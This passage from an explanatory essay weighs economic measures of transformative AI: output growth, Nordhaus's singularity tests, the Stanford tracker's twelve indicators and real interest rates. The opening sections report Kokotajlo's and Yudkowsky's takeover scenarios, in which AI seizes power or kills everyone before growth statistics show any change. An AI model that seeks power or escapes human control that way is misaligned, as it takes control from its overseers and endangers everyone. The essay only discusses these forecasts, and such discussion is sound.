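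Kokotajlo also gave a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and this was already hard to reverse, but world growth accelerated noticeably only around 1850. A commenter replied that Kokotajlo should look at the leading countries instead of the world. The British population grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% from 1500 to 1700. Even the earlier rate was fast for its time, since growth of 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have multiplied the population more than 4,000-fold. An observer watching Britain would have had much more warning than one watching world totals.

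The commenter's modern equivalent was US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, which means growth of about 5% a year followed by 10%. Much of the upheaval would come during the second doubling, when US growth would already be unusual. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure and that his historical example was weaker than he had thought. But he maintained that the point of no return could still come first.

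Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post and reported a different reply from Christiano. Christiano argued that new AI products may take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy them and speed up growth in the months or years before much better versions appeared. He still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Kokotajlo found some of these points helpful but stood by the post, and said he wanted more people to argue the other side.

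Kokotajlo shows that the two events need not coincide. His argument that the point of no return will probably come first is less convincing, because it depends on whether taking power is easier for AI than doing ordinary jobs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another prominent writer on AI risk, expects a more extreme version, in which growth stays around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, so growth statistics would give no warning.

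### Nordhaus's tests

Advanced AI should change more than total output. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an "economic singularity" was approaching, a point after which improvements in computing and AI make the economy grow ever faster. He concluded that it was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Takeoff Tracker, now called the Transformation Tracker, keeps three of the six. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains the choices.

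| Nordhaus's test | In the tracker? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Yes | Automation should raise output per hour |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Machines replace paid labour |
| Information capital's share rises | Yes | Growth would depend on chips and software |
| Capital can easily replace labour | No | Timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
| Capital rises relative to output | No | The ratio could move either way |
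| More productivity growth goes unmeasured | No | Standard accounts leave it out by definition |

The ratio of capital to output could rise at first, as companies build data centres before they have automated much work. But once machines can run the economy and keep improving, each machine should produce more every year, and the ratio should fall. The ratio is a poor test for a singularity because either a rise or a fall would be consistent with one. The lab plans to use its work on GDP-B, which adds consumer surplus to GDP, to measure hidden productivity growth.

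The tracker adds other signs of an economy that runs with little human labour. One is the "network-adjusted" capital share, the fraction of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. If a customer pays $100 for a computer, and $70 ultimately goes to workers at the manufacturer and its suppliers while $30 goes to the owners of factories and equipment, the share is 30%. If it reached 100% in electronics, machines could make more machines without paid human work at any stage.

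### Twelve indicators

To judge whether an indicator is unusual, the lab fits a straight-line trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how long fluctuations around the trend tend to last. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming that the indicator only fluctuated around the trend line's 2010 level and allowing for uncertainty about the trend itself. The indicator's latest one-year average counts as mild evidence of transformation if it is higher than 80% of the simulated values, and as strong evidence if it is higher than 95% of them. An average in the bottom 20% counts against transformation, and anything else is neutral.

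The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reported in June that two of the 12 US indicators showed strong evidence, three showed mild evidence and seven were neutral. On 1 July, the lab moved real interest rates from neutral to mild evidence.

| Evidence on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
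| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity and labour productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics, and its maximum across industries; growth in energy consumption |

Six of the 12 indicators are in the mild or strong categories. If every indicator had only fluctuated around its 2010 level, chance would put an average of 2.4 there. But a trend that began long before generative AI can also produce a high rating. For example, if capital's share of income had been 35% in 2010 and had risen by 0.2 percentage points every year since, it would be 38.2% in 2026. If its usual fluctuations were about one point, the tracker would rate this as strong evidence, even though the trend had not changed since 2010.

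The lab deliberately chose the 2010 baseline because it regards the persistence of such trends as evidence. That is defensible, since capital's share would rise over a long period in an economy that was slowly automating. But a long-running trend is weak evidence that AI has recently changed anything, and both of the strong indicators are continuing old trends. Computing equipment has only regained the share it had in the early 2000s.

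The neutral indicators are more informative. Output growth is near its historical average, and neither measure of productivity has moved far from its recent levels. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far. The network-adjusted capital share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, so it gives no sign yet that machines are making machines with less and less human work. The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

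### Why interest rates could move first

Financial prices can respond to an event before it happens. When a reader suggested using AI companies' share prices instead of world GDP, Kokotajlo agreed that they were a significantly better measure, though still not a great one. Share prices mostly reflect the profits investors expect particular companies to earn, whereas real interest rates (rates after inflation) depend on what people expect for the whole economy.

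People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them more interest. In a standard model of saving, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + θg,

where ρ measures people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and expected growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 20%, the rate rises to 21%.

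A long-term bond reflects such expectations early. Suppose everyone becomes certain that growth will stay at 2% for five years and then jump to 20% for the next five. The yield on a ten-year bond would immediately rise from 3% to about 12%, although output wouldn't accelerate for another five years. If people thought the boom had a one-in-ten chance, the yield would rise to just 3.6%.

Fear of an AI catastrophe could also raise interest rates, because people who doubt they will live to spend their savings have less reason to save. Interest rates might therefore give some warning even in Kokotajlo's scenarios, if enough investors saw the danger coming. But a rise in rates wouldn't show whether investors expected great wealth or disaster.

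The tracker uses the yield on inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds. In July it rated this yield as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. Real yields fell for much of the period before 2019, so the 2010 baseline makes this test stricter because yields must first recover from that fall. Still, a mild rise could have many causes, such as more government borrowing or competition among companies for money to build data centres. Data-centre investment would be an effect of AI, but it can raise interest rates without anyone expecting growth of 20%.

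Bond yields near their normal range are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth within ten years. Many investors may still think it possible, because a one-in-ten chance has only a small effect on yields. Investors may also be wrong.

### Growth after full automation

If machines could do every job, including building more machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Output would grow in proportion to the stock of machines, and better technology would make it grow faster. The effect on measured GDP growth is ambiguous, however, because it depends on what the machines make.

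If AI systems made more of everything people already buy, measured growth would be enormous. But people may not want 100 times as much bread. They might spend their extra income on things machines can't make more of, such as land in central London or paintings by dead artists. Wentworth's argument about price weights implies that slow-growing products like these could then dominate GDP.

Automated laboratories and factories might instead produce mostly new goods, which price indexes handle badly. For example, suppose an economy produces only bread and sells 100 loaves at $1 each in the first year. In the second year, people spend $50 on a new medicine and buy only 50 loaves, still at $1. The medicine has no first-year price, so a standard index uses only the price of bread, which hasn't changed. Real GDP is $100 in both years and measured growth is zero, even if the medicine cures a fatal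 disease.

Measured growth can also be too high. If someone learned to produce caviar very cheaply and then built a car that ran on it, GDP measured at this year's prices might rise sharply because caviar is expensive now, even though people would mostly be driving as before.

Laws could also keep AI out of large parts of the economy. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will prevent AI from changing housing or medicine. Very capable AI might then exist for years without making most people much richer. Cotra's definition covers this case in principle, because it is based on what would happen if people used AI wherever it was profitable, but no statistics agency measures that.

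AI insiders often predict growth fast enough to outweigh such problems. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites two examples. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI could push growth to 10% or 15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests 30% or more. Moll and Imas agree that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% or 5% as a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, AI could be extraordinarily capable for a decade and still fail Nadella's main test.

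Even radical automation by 2030 might not raise growth to the higher thresholds. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. GDP grows 15% a year, which is too slow for a four-year doubling or for Cotra's definition of transformative AI.
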